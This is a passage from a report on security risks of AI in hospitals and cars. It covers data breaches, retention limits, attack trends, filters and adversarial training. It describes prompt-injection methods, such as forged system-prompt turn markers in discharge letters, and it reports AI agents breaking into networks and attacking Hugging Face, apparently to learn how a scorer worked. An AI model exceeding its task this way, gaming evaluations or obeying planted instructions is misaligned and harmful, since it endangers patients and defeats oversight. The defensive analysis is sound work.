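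Change Healthcare handles claims and payments for much of the US health system. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told senators that criminals used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal on 12 February 2024. The portal did not require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. The criminals moved to other systems, copied data, and encrypted the company's systems nine days after entering. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Change Healthcare* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) dates the break-in a day earlier and says that the intruder went undetected for ten days and created administrator accounts in that time.

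UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom (Southwick, 2024), but paying cannot prove that criminals have destroyed every copy of the data. The company also took a long time to establish whose data the criminals had. The US health department's (HHS) *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions* records a placeholder of 500 people in July 2024, an estimate of 190 million in January 2025 and 192.7 million in July 2025. Witty attributed part of the delay to damage the attack had done to the files.

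Change Healthcare says it knows of no misuse of the stolen data and has found no medical-record databases in it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth estimates 190M people impacted by Change Healthcare cyberattack*. This is only partly reassuring, because insurance claims can also reveal illnesses. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare* says the data included information on diagnoses.

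The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reached Volkswagen's exposed car data without a stolen login while investigating a whistleblower's tip. Flüpke and Kreil's slides, *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, trace a search through the company's web addresses and directories that ended at a memory dump, a copy of everything a running program holds in memory. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, the dump came from a CARIAD application and contained the credentials for the Amazon cloud storage where the car data was kept. The data had been accessible for months, according to a report by the news agency DPA in Carsifu, *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024). CARIAD has since closed the gap and says it has no sign that anyone besides the club got in.

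### Tools that staff adopt themselves

The best recent figure on unapproved AI comes from a survey commissioned by Imprivata, which sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the results. The survey covered 250 people responsible for security or AI strategy in healthcare. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Health care's emerging risk* that 72% of them said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval. This is the share of respondents who know of at least some unapproved use. It doesn't measure how many of a hospital's staff use such tools, or how often they enter patient data. In the same survey, 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them.

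Usage figures for OpenEvidence help explain why a ban is hard to maintain. ICT&health describes a JAMA study of 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, made between January 2024 and June 2026. The tool is free for physicians, so they can start using it without asking a hospital to buy it. These figures don't measure how many queries contained patient details, and a question about a drug's side effects need not contain any. At Monument, the chief information officer faced objections after restricting access.

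An AI agent can leak data without anyone uploading a file. Bettelheim recounts a 2024 case in Ontario in which a meeting agent from Otter, a transcription company, joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. To prevent this, the hospital needed to remove former staff from the invitation and have someone admit each participant. Blocking chatbot websites would not have prevented it.

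Outside AI agents may also access stored data without authorization. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that broke into non-public parts of a government network while researching public health spending in Australia in 2026. The network held information on the national health programme, but this does not show that the agent took patients' records.

### Why a leak cannot be undone

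Patients cannot replace a leaked medical history the way they can replace a stolen card number or password. Someone can still lose a job over a psychiatric admission decades later, and a genetic condition may also concern relatives who never visited the hospital.

Credit monitoring, the usual compensation, doesn't address this harm. Johns Hopkins offered patients 12 months of it, although the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details. Credit monitoring can alert patients to a loan taken out in their name, but not to an employer or a former partner reading their list of medicines.

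Location traces are just as permanent, because the places someone visited last year can't change. They also identify people without including a name. The place where a car is usually parked overnight suggests an address, and the place where it usually spends weekdays suggests an employer. Suppose 50 cars park overnight on the same street, and one car in 200 in the town spends its weekdays at the hospital. On average, chance alone would put only 0.25 of the street's cars at the hospital, so a car that does go there is probably the only one. A property register or a walk past the house can then supply a name, which links the rest of the trace to a known person.

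The Volkswagen data contained precise positions for 460,000 of the cars. Techzine reports an accuracy of 10 centimetres, but that is probably the precision of the stored coordinates, since satellite positioning in an ordinary car is often off by metres. Even an error of several metres is small enough to identify the right driveway. The system logged a position each time the car was switched off, according to TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*. It therefore recorded where people went, which is more revealing than the routes it mostly left out.

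Motor1 reports that journalists at *Der Spiegel* used the data to follow a mayor's car between her town hall and her physiotherapist, and found 35 electric cars belonging to Hamburg's police. They also found drivers who worked for Germany's foreign intelligence service or went to the US air base at Ramstein. heise online adds that the data could have shown who regularly parked at a brothel, a prison or an addiction clinic, which would have been useful for blackmail.

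CARIAD responded that it collected only pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name. But Dataconomy's *Your VW electric car might have been tracked for months* (2024) reports that much of the vehicle data could be linked to owners' names, home addresses and phone numbers. Identifying every owner would have taken more work without those contact details, but a code gives owners little protection when the data shows their car returning to the same driveway every night.

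### Keeping less, for less time

Minimisation means collecting only what a task requires. CARIAD said it collected the data to improve charging and software. For much of that work, engineers could use the battery's charge, the temperature and the type of charger, with the position rounded to the nearest 10 kilometres. If they need to know whether people charge at home, the car can send "home" or "elsewhere" instead of coordinates. In a hospital, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a spreadsheet formula can paste in the column headings and two invented rows instead of patient records.

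Retention limits reduce what a thief finds among the data that remains. Suppose a hospital records *v* visits a day and deletes each recording and transcript after *R* days. An intruder copies everything in the store on the first day, then everything new for *D* days until someone notices:

visits exposed = *v* × (*R* + *D*)

The table assumes 1,000 visits a day. The ten-day column uses the length of the undetected period alleged in the Iowa lawsuit.

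| Retention | Exposed by a single copy | Exposed over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7,000 | 17,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 90 days | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| 365 days | 365,000 | 375,000 |

Cutting retention from a year to 30 days reduces the number of recordings exposed in a ten-day intrusion by 89%. Cutting it further to 7 days removes 57.5% of the remainder. Even if the hospital deleted every recording immediately, an intruder who could intercept new ones would still get 10,000 in ten days. Once retention is below a week or two, the hospital therefore gains more from detecting intrusions faster than from shortening retention further.

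Backups can cancel the benefit of deleting recordings early. If the vendor deletes recordings after 7 days but keeps each daily backup for 90, the oldest backup contains visits from 97 days ago. At 1,000 visits a day, an intruder who copies all the backups gets 97,000 visits instead of 7,000. The retention period in a contract should therefore run until the last backup containing the recording is deleted.

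Shorter retention works differently for cars, because nearly every car appears in even a week of data. Suppose each of 800,000 cars reports its position four times a day. Cutting retention from a year to a week reduces the number of stored positions from about 1.17 billion to 22.4 million, but the data still covers all 800,000 cars, and seven nights are usually enough to identify a driver's home. Shorter retention does help hide less frequent trips. If a driver visits a clinic once every 30 days, a week of data has about a 23% chance of including a visit, while a year of data includes about twelve. To protect drivers' identities as well, the carmaker has to store coarser positions or none.

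The hospital can't apply the same retention limits to the medical record, and when something goes wrong, investigators need the exact input the model received. The hospital can delete prompts quickly and still support investigations if it logs which documents and versions went into each prompt, without their text. An investigator can then rebuild the input from the medical record. Audio has no other copy, so the hospital has to decide how many days clinicians need to report a suspicious note and keep recordings for that long.

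### Keys and separate stores

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. It protects the data on a stolen disk or lost backup, but it does much less against an intruder with a valid login, because the system decrypts records for the intruder as it would for the real user. Cloud storage usually does the same for any program that presents the right credentials, so encryption alone would probably not have protected the Volkswagen data.

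The security team therefore has to control who and what can use the encryption keys. It can keep them in a dedicated service that decrypts data on request without releasing the keys. It can also give each program credentials that expire within hours, open only the files that program needs and work only from the company's network. Expiry alone would have been a weak defence at Volkswagen, where the exposed file was the latest memory dump, because an attacker could have taken new credentials from a new dump whenever the old ones expired. The network restriction would have made stolen credentials useless from outside.

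A hospital can also hold the encryption key to data that a vendor stores. This doesn't hide the text from the vendor, which needs it in readable form while the model processes it. But when the contract ends, the hospital can destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. If each day's recordings have their own key, the hospital can delete one day's recordings everywhere at once by destroying that key. Destroying a key doesn't affect readable text that someone exported earlier.

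Storing data in separate systems limits how much an intruder can reach with one stolen credential. A carmaker can keep owners' contact details and location data in different systems with different administrators. Backups should be stored in an account that the main system's administrators can't alter, so an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can't encrypt the backups too. A vendor should store each hospital's data separately, so a break-in at one hospital doesn't expose the others' data.

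Access logs help investigators work out what an intruder saw, if they are complete. Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, found that some configurations of its MyChart patient portal could let someone view records without leaving an entry in the audit trail. It discovered this by testing its software with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*. An organisation that reports no sign of access should be able to say which kinds of access its logs would have recorded.

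### Contracts and approved tools

In the US, a hospital that lets a company handle patient data on its behalf needs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to the health privacy law HIPAA. The University of Iowa's health system told staff years ago that tools such as ChatGPT would need a security review and such an agreement before use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Iowa health system warns against using ChatGPT to draft patient letters*. The agreement doesn't by itself settle how long each copy is kept. For each item in the inventory, the contract should state the maximum retention period, where the vendor and its subcontractors store the item, and whether anyone may train a model on it.

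The contract should also require the vendor to keep an up-to-date list of whose data it holds. In the Oracle Health case, AdventHealth learned of the January 2025 hack in March but received the list of affected patients only on 31 October. Oracle had asked for a delay because of the investigation, so it is unclear how much of the wait was spent identifying people. A hospital can check before a breach how quickly the vendor can identify affected patients by asking it to produce the list as an exercise.

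A ban on unapproved chatbots works better if staff have an approved alternative. In July 2026, Fox and Whetstine (2026), who run USA Health in Alabama, told employees not to put patient data into unapproved chatbots, and in the same message listed the AI tools already available to them. Other hospitals have brought a popular tool under their own control. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence* reports that the Los Angeles hospital put OpenEvidence inside its record system, where the tool can use a patient's medicines and allergies. Monument blocked the same product, so a hospital has to approve the particular arrangement as well as the product. The vendor still holds a copy of the data after approval, but the hospital can set terms for it.

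Technical controls can catch some of the remaining uploads. Software on hospital computers can block unapproved AI sites and scan outgoing files for medical record numbers, which have a predictable format. The scan should easily detect a spreadsheet like the one at Johns Hopkins. Neither control would stop a physician from describing a patient in ordinary prose on a personal phone.

Hospital contracts do not cover data that patients upload themselves. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #503* warns that HIPAA no longer protects health information once someone has shared it with a commercial chatbot company. A hospital that lets patients download their records can at least show that warning beside the download button.

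### Testing whether deletion works

A hospital can test deletion with an invented patient. Before the product goes live, a tester records a mock visit with a made-up name and an unusual phrase, then lets the system process it normally. The tester lists every place where the phrase appears, which often reveals copies missing from the inventory. After requesting deletion and waiting for the agreed period, the tester searches those places again and asks the assistant about the invented patient. The retrieval index deserves particular attention because the assistant can keep quoting a letter from it after the letter has been deleted from the record.

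Backups need a separate test, in which the vendor restores a backup made after the deletion deadline and searches it for the deleted data while the hospital watches. A carmaker can do the same with a test car, a made-up owner and a distinctive board placed in front of the camera. It should check the labelling contractor's copy of the video as well as its own. If anyone has trained a model on the deleted data, the model's parameters need the separate membership test used for unlearning.

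These tests depend on the vendor's cooperation, which the contract can require. If someone uploads a file to a public tool, the hospital has no right to that cooperation and can only ask the provider which systems held the file, when each copy will expire and whether any of it entered a training set.

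## Judging how attacks will change over the system's life

A car sold this year may still be on the road in the 2040s, and hospitals often keep scanners and infusion pumps for a decade or more. Threat ratings made before release describe the attackers of that year, so the assessor must also decide which later attackers to plan for. Published attack statistics can mislead because they mix attacks of any kind on hospitals and carmakers, attacks on AI systems, and attacks carried out with AI, and a rise in one need not mean a rise in the others.

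### Attacks on hospitals and carmakers

US health organisations must report any breach affecting 500 or more people to the health department, which publishes a list. TechTarget's *Biggest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2026, so far* (2026) cites 189 reports for 2026 up to 9 June, 173 of them for hacking or other IT incidents, with more than 19 million people affected.

The list dates each breach by when it was reported, which can be long after the attack. The year's largest entry at that point came from TriZetto, a billing company. An intruder had been reading its records since November 2024, but TriZetto noticed in October 2025 and filed its report in February 2026. The reported size of a breach can also change. By October 2026, the count for the January 2025 Oracle Health break-in had reached nearly 20 million people, far above earlier filings (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Health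 Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*). That is about as many people as were affected by all the breaches reported in the first five months of 2026.

The total number of people affected is a poor guide to the trend because one large breach can dominate it. In 2024, health organisations filed 592 hacking reports covering 259 million people, but about 190 million of those people were affected by the Change Healthcare breach, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025). An analysis by the security company Bridewell, reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Healthcare Data Breaches Surge Across the U.S., Exposing Persistent Security Gaps* (2026), shows the number of people affected falling from 289 million in 2024 to 63 million in 2025, while the number of organisations reporting incidents rose. Without Change Healthcare's 192.7 million, the number fell from about 96 million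 to 63 million, a drop of a third instead of nearly four-fifths. The number of hacking reports is a steadier measure, although it gives a small clinic the same weight as a national insurer.

The FBI counts complaints from victims, and published accounts of its 2025 figures disagree. AHA (2026) reports 460 ransomware attacks on US health care and 182 data breaches, while TechTarget's *FBI IC3* reports 278 ransomware attacks and the same 182 breaches. Since 278 and 182 add up to 460, one of the two probably mistook the combined total for the ransomware count. Health care had fewer than 258 ransomware complaints in 2024, so the lower figure implies growth of at least 8% and the higher one at least 78%. Across all sectors, ransomware complaints rose 14%, from 3,156 to 3,611, according to SC Media (2026).

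The FBI's loss figures are much too low to use for planning. Victims reported about $12 million in ransomware losses in all of 2024, yet UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom that year. As Paubox, an email security vendor, points out, the totals also leave out the cost of disrupted business, which can be most of the damage for a hospital.

Comparitech, a research company that tracks ransomware worldwide, counted 410 attacks on health care in the first half of 2026, up from 360 in the previous six months (TechTarget, *Healthcare ransomware attacks surge 14% amid growing cyberthreats*, 2026). Attacks on hospitals and other care providers rose only 3%, and those on US providers fell by over 7%, while attacks on suppliers and other health businesses rose 36%. These counts rely partly on what ransomware gangs claim, so they can include false claims and miss victims who pay quietly. If the shift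 towards suppliers is real, it matters for generative products because most hospitals get their models from outside.

According to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks on organisations of all kinds in the year to August 2026, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. Official counts can change meaning when others repeat them. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) opens by linking 200 attacks to hostile states, but later gives 200 as the total number of incidents that affected critical infrastructure and its suppliers. It attributes three-quarters of attacks on infrastructure over a year to states.

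Carmakers have no public register comparable to the US health list. The most quoted automotive counts come from companies such as Upstream, which sell vehicle security and benefit from a rising total. These counts can treat a car thief's signal relay, ransomware at a dealership and a researcher's demonstration as one incident each, so they are more useful as collections of cases than as a measure of growth. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million directly, according to Constantin, and Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* adds that it hurt suppliers and the wider economy. It was an attack on a carmaker's business, so it is not evidence of how often anyone attacks a driving model.

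### Attacks on AI systems

Nobody publishes an official count of attacks on AI systems in hospitals or cars. The public AI Incident Database draws largely on press reports and mixes ordinary errors with attacks. MITRE's ATLAS focuses on attacks, but many of its case studies are demonstrations by researchers.

Both collections depend on someone noticing an attack and making it public. A hospital that finds a planted sentence in a referral letter may have no duty to report it if no records leaked. The hospital may also never find the sentence, because few physicians suspected manipulation in the experiment with hostile hidden instructions. A low count could therefore mean few attacks or many undetected ones.

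A hospital can track attacks over time by searching incoming documents for planted instructions each month and recording the number found per 10,000 documents. It should keep the search method constant or, when changing it, run the old and new methods side by side for a few months. Otherwise, better detection will look like an increase in attacks.

### Attacks carried out with AI

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, so there is no earlier year for comparison. Paubox reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses. The Record's *FBI* puts all complaints at 1,008,597, so the AI share is 2.2%. The category covers AI-enabled crime in general, including scams. The count also depends on victims recognising AI, and employees deceived by a well-written email seldom know whether AI wrote it.

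Three incidents are better evidence than the complaint figures of what attackers can do with AI. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's Claude model for most of the intrusion work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported obtaining logins that did not work. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service. If a group used a downloaded model, the developer would have no such record, so disclosures by AI companies will miss those cases.

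In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A month earlier, in the Australian case that Bettelheim recounts, an OpenAI agent had broken into a government network that held information on Medicare, the national health programme.

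In the last two incidents, the intruder was an AI agent pursuing some other task. A list of attackers limited to criminals, insiders, vandals and states omits this case, so a hospital or carmaker should add it to the threat model and include its own agents. Adding the second and third series together would count the Hugging Face break-in twice, because AI agents attacked a company that distributes AI models.

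### How fast attacking models are improving

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete self-contained hacking tasks without help, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a web application. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, having timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

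According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model moves the later estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

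Over two years, a doubling time of 8 months gives an 8-fold increase (three doublings), while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives about a 34-fold increase (about 5.1 doublings).

| Time ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 34 times |
| 5 years | 181 times | About 7,000 times |
| 10 years | About 33,000 times | About 48 million times |

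Two years of growth from a 16-minute horizon would bring it to about two hours at the slower rate and nine hours at the faster one. Models have already exceeded both projections. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did almost as well. AISI doesn't know whether these two models mark a new trend or a single jump. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so its tests can barely measure these models. Developers have since released stronger ones.

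The last row of the table shows why nobody should extend the curve over a vehicle's whole life. Multiplying 16 minutes by 48 million gives a task that would take an expert about 1,500 years. AISI itself calls the curve an imperfect model, not a prediction.

AISI also built two simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long chain of steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack on one of them. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished that attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the attack on the other network in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the 95% intervals for that attack are 26% to 88% for the newer Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so the results don't establish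 which model is better at it. The networks had no active defenders and the model started with access to them, which is a good deal easier than breaking into a hospital that monitors its systems.

The horizon measures the length of task a model can finish, so a horizon 34 times longer does not mean 34 times as many attacks. The number of attacks also depends on who can use the model, what it costs to run, how many targets are worth attacking and how well defended they are. Task length hardly matters for some attacks on generative systems, such as adding a misleading sentence to a referral letter, which someone can do in a few minutes without help.

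The measure is more useful for checking individual threat ratings. For example, the roadside sign had medium feasibility at 18 points. If AI let a merely proficient attacker design the sign within a week, the total would fall to 12, feasibility would rise to high and the risk value would go from 4 to 5. The hidden instruction in a letter already had high feasibility, so a better model can't raise its rating. The assessor should therefore check most carefully the threats rated difficult only because they take time or skill. Requiring physical access to the car gives longer-lasting protection.

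### What official forecasts expect

The NCSC has published a series of assessments of how attackers will use AI. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It didn't say by how much, so later attack counts can't show whether it was right.

In its more specific assessment from May 2025, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, NCSC expects attacks to become more frequent and intense, mostly through better versions of existing methods. It expects the largest gains in finding and exploiting software flaws, and notes that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days. NCSC also considers it almost certain that attackers will exploit AI systems connected to an organisation's data and equipment. It lists prompt injection and supply-chain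 attacks among the techniques attackers can already use to get from a model into wider systems.

The same assessment judges advanced attacks that are automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027". UK intelligence analysts use that word for a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, which is far too high for a carmaker to ignore. AISI's tests on simulated networks don't contradict the forecast, because the models started inside the networks and didn't have to break in. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence against the forecast because agents attacked a real company, but they ran with a leading developer's computing resources, which few criminals have.

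The NCSC has since published an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Constantin reports that the NCSC, in its annual review of November 2026, considers attackers highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* includes hospitals among the expected targets. Readers should check the original wording of such forecasts, because the summary by the trade association techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, uses "likely" where the NCSC uses "highly likely". On the analysts' scale, "likely" means about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%.

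These forecasts cover attackers' use of AI. None gives an expected number of attacks on clinical or driving models, so an assessor who wants that number will have to estimate it and label it as a guess.

### Whether attackers will bother with the model

People who expect rapid growth can point to AISI's results and to how quickly AI now finds flaws in ordinary software. Boston 25 News reports that in late October 2026, governments and companies rushed to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped find in a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Infosecurity Magazine identifies the language as PHP and reports that the NCSC sent 110,000 warnings to UK organisations.

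Hospitals seem poorly placed to keep up. TechTarget cites figures from Fortified Health Security, which sells security services to hospitals. The company's critical and high-risk findings rose 60% in the first half of 2026, while the share that hospitals fixed fell from 23.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 6.4% in the first quarter of 2026. If both figures applied to the same findings, the number left open would have almost doubled. Some of the increase in findings may come from better scanning. Hospitals and carmakers are connecting more models to more data and equipment, which gives attackers more places to attack.

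The opposing case is that attackers use whatever takes the least effort, which for most of them is still a stolen password. Constantin reports that 88% of the NCSC's incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) adds that no AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

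Conventional attacks can also severely damage medical suppliers. In March 2026, attackers took over the device management system of Stryker, a medical equipment maker, and used it to wipe the company's devices remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'* links the attack to Handala, a group associated with Iran. The attackers did not need to deceive an AI model because the management system could already erase every device.

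The second case is stronger for criminals who want money. A ransomware gang may earn millions by encrypting a hospital's records but nothing by removing an allergy from a discharge summary. Better AI also makes phishing and password theft cheaper, so it doesn't by itself give criminals more reason to attack models instead. A hospital with limited money should therefore prioritise multi-factor authentication and prompt patching over defences against rare attacks on models.

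The argument is weaker for other attackers. A patient who wants an opioid prescription, or a vandal with a printer, has no stolen password and may find the model the easiest target. A state that wants to harm one person unnoticed might prefer causing a wrong dose to a conspicuous break-in. Criminals could also turn to attacking models once assistants can search records and send messages, because a planted instruction could then serve the same purpose as a stolen login. An assessor should rate these attackers separately instead of averaging them into one forecast.

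### Setting review dates and triggers

Since nobody can forecast the attacker of 2036, the assessor can limit how long any judgement stays in force. Suppose a team wants to look at a rating again before attackers' time horizon has grown by a factor *g*. The longest it can wait is:

*t* = *d* × log₂ *g*

A fourfold increase takes two doublings (log₂ *g* = 2), so the wait is 16 months if the horizon doubles every 8 months and about 9 months if it doubles every 4.7. It would be reasonable to review entries every nine months if they depend on the attacker's time or skill, and once a year otherwise. A team responsible for a robotaxi fleet might choose a lower limit than fourfold.

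Updating the rating only on fixed dates would have missed the jump in spring 2026, so outside events should also require a new rating. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Event | What to rate again | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier of the model, its data or its updates reports a break-in | Every entry that assumes the model file is genuine | Same day |
| Someone discloses a critical flaw in software the system uses | Every attack path that passes through that software | Two days |
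| Staff find a planted instruction in the organisation's own documents | The entry point it used, and every other system that reads the same source | Two days |
| A freely downloadable model matches the best hacking results of restricted ones | Every entry that relies on an AI company to block or report misuse | Two weeks |
| An AI model beats active defenders in a public test | Every entry that relies on staff noticing an intruder | One month |
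| An official forecast changes | The attacker the team is planning for | Next scheduled meeting |

The short deadlines reflect the NCSC's finding that attackers may use a newly disclosed flaw within days. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which would supply the public test in the fifth row. The team should assign a named person to watch for each event, since an unmonitored trigger is no better than a fixed date.

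Decisions about hardware can't wait for a later review, because a carmaker can change software after the sale but can't easily add a sensor or a faster computer to cars already on the road. For hardware, it is safer to assume that at some point in the car's life, anyone will be able to cheaply buy the skill that now takes a team of experts. The carmaker can then set the points for expertise and elapsed time to zero for every threat on its list and see which attacks become easy. If only a hardware change would stop one of these attacks from causing serious harm, the carmaker has to make that change before production begins.

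## Filtering inputs and training models to resist attack

Hospitals and carmakers can update the software around a model long after it enters service. Much of this software is meant to stop hostile input from misleading the model, by blocking the input, cleaning it or marking its source. Developers can also train the model itself to resist such input.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

An input filter examines a request or document before the model reads it. An output filter examines the answer before a person sees it or software acts on it. The simplest filters search for fixed patterns. Others are classifiers, small models that learn from examples of harmless and hostile text and block anything that scores above a threshold. A filter can also be a large language model instructed to judge the text. Goh and colleagues recommend filtering both requests and responses, but note that an attacker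 may get past safeguards by swapping letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. A text normaliser like the one in the *ReasonBreak* experiments could undo some of these swaps.

*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) compares filters on two medical tasks. The easier task is spotting identifiers such as names and record numbers, which have regular formats. Fixed patterns classified 98.5% of prompts correctly in 0.05 milliseconds each, with one false alarm among 832 harmless prompts. The harder task is judging whether a message is safe. Classifiers on local hardware took 16 to 26 milliseconds but were much less accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cloud model that averaged 1.6 seconds. Gemini classified 89.5% of messages correctly and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the safe ones. Since 96.8% of the messages it flagged were unsafe, these figures imply that it missed about 18% of the unsafe messages.

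Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because nearly all requests are harmless. If a hospital handles 10,000 harmless clinical requests a day, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly stops:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 requests a day

At Gemini's 2.7%, there would be 270 false alarms. Reviewing even 100 at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. If there were also ten attacks that day and the filter caught nine, only 9 of the 109 alarms (8%) would be real, and staff might soon start dismissing alarms without looking.

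Blocking a request can also hurt the person who made it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests general-purpose filters on high-risk medical questions and finds that the user gets a rejection with no clinical guidance. Someone asking about an overdose, for example, may need an emergency number. False alarms can also affect some users more than others. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) reports that a detector for training chatbots often misjudged informal messages and harmless ones with little medical content, while it missed subtle injections.

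A filter's miss rate can be higher than the system's attack success rate, because the model may refuse some of the attacks the filter misses. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports both the share of jailbreaks that pass the filter and the share that also succeed against the model behind it. If 20% pass the filter and the model refuses half of those, 10% of attacks succeed. A buyer who sees only the 10% figure can't tell how much protection would remain if the model were changed.

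### Marking text and ranking instructions

Marking is meant to give a model the boundary between instructions and data that it lacks. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. Neither method requires retraining, but the model may still follow a planted instruction.

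Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, usually with the vendor's system prompt first, then the user, then retrieved documents. They write training examples in which the sources conflict. For example, the system prompt might contain an instruction to write a complete discharge summary, while a retrieved letter contains an instruction to leave out the allergies. The correct answer would include the allergies. After training on many such examples, the model is less likely to follow the lower-ranked source.

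An attacker can respond by imitating a higher-ranked source. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used the model's own turn markers to add a forged system instruction to the end of discharge letters. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, then recommended the attacker's chosen drug in all 50 cases. Software should remove such markers from incoming text, but an attacker can also imitate a system prompt in ordinary words.

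Ranking doesn't address false claims like those in the surgical overlays, because a model could rank every instruction correctly and still accept the claims as true. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes a defence against such claims for systems where several medical models work together. One model labels each sentence of a record as an observation or an interpretation. Another determines whether any interpretation supports the proposed decision, and only then does the system check the interpretations against the observations. An attacker who invents a blood result instead of a diagnosis might still succeed. The paper also tests a defence that relies only on instructions, which lowered attack success by 1 to 8 percentage points on one benchmark and made almost no difference on *MPIB*.

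### Adversarial training, image cleaning and checks across frames

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. In its strongest form, the training software searches for the small change δ that most increases the model's error on an example, then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is the input, *y* the correct answer, *L* the error and ε the largest change allowed. Training repeats the inner search as the parameters change, so training a large model takes much more computation. The model may also become less accurate on ordinary inputs. This training protects only against the kind of change included in the search, so training against faint pixel noise can't be expected to protect a car from a sentence on a roadside board.

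*SafeMed-R1* (2025) trains two versions of a medical vision-language model, one on clean data and one on a mix of clean and attacked data, and tests each with and without an attack. A buyer should ask for all four results, because a model that is accurate under attack can still have become less accurate on ordinary patients.

Image purification leaves the model unchanged and compresses, smooths or rebuilds the input image to try to remove an attacker's changes while keeping the content. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes methods that leave the image alone and correct the numbers the model has converted it into. Medical images are difficult to purify because the finding itself may be a faint detail, such as a hairline fracture, that smoothing could erase along with the noise. Purification may also fail to stop the attack. In *When Background Matters* (2026),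 an attack on medical VLMs stayed effective after software added random noise to the images or applied ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds them.

Consistency checks compare the model's results across video frames and reject a result that appears only briefly. A car might accept a new speed limit only after reading it in four of five frames. At ten frames a second, this takes about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. The check should catch an attack that alters a single frame, as in some of the surgical tests, but not a printed sign that stays in view. The carmaker also has to choose where to apply the check, because waiting half a second to accept a speed limit does little harm, but waiting that long to brake for a pedestrian could cause a collision.

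### NutVLM for driving models

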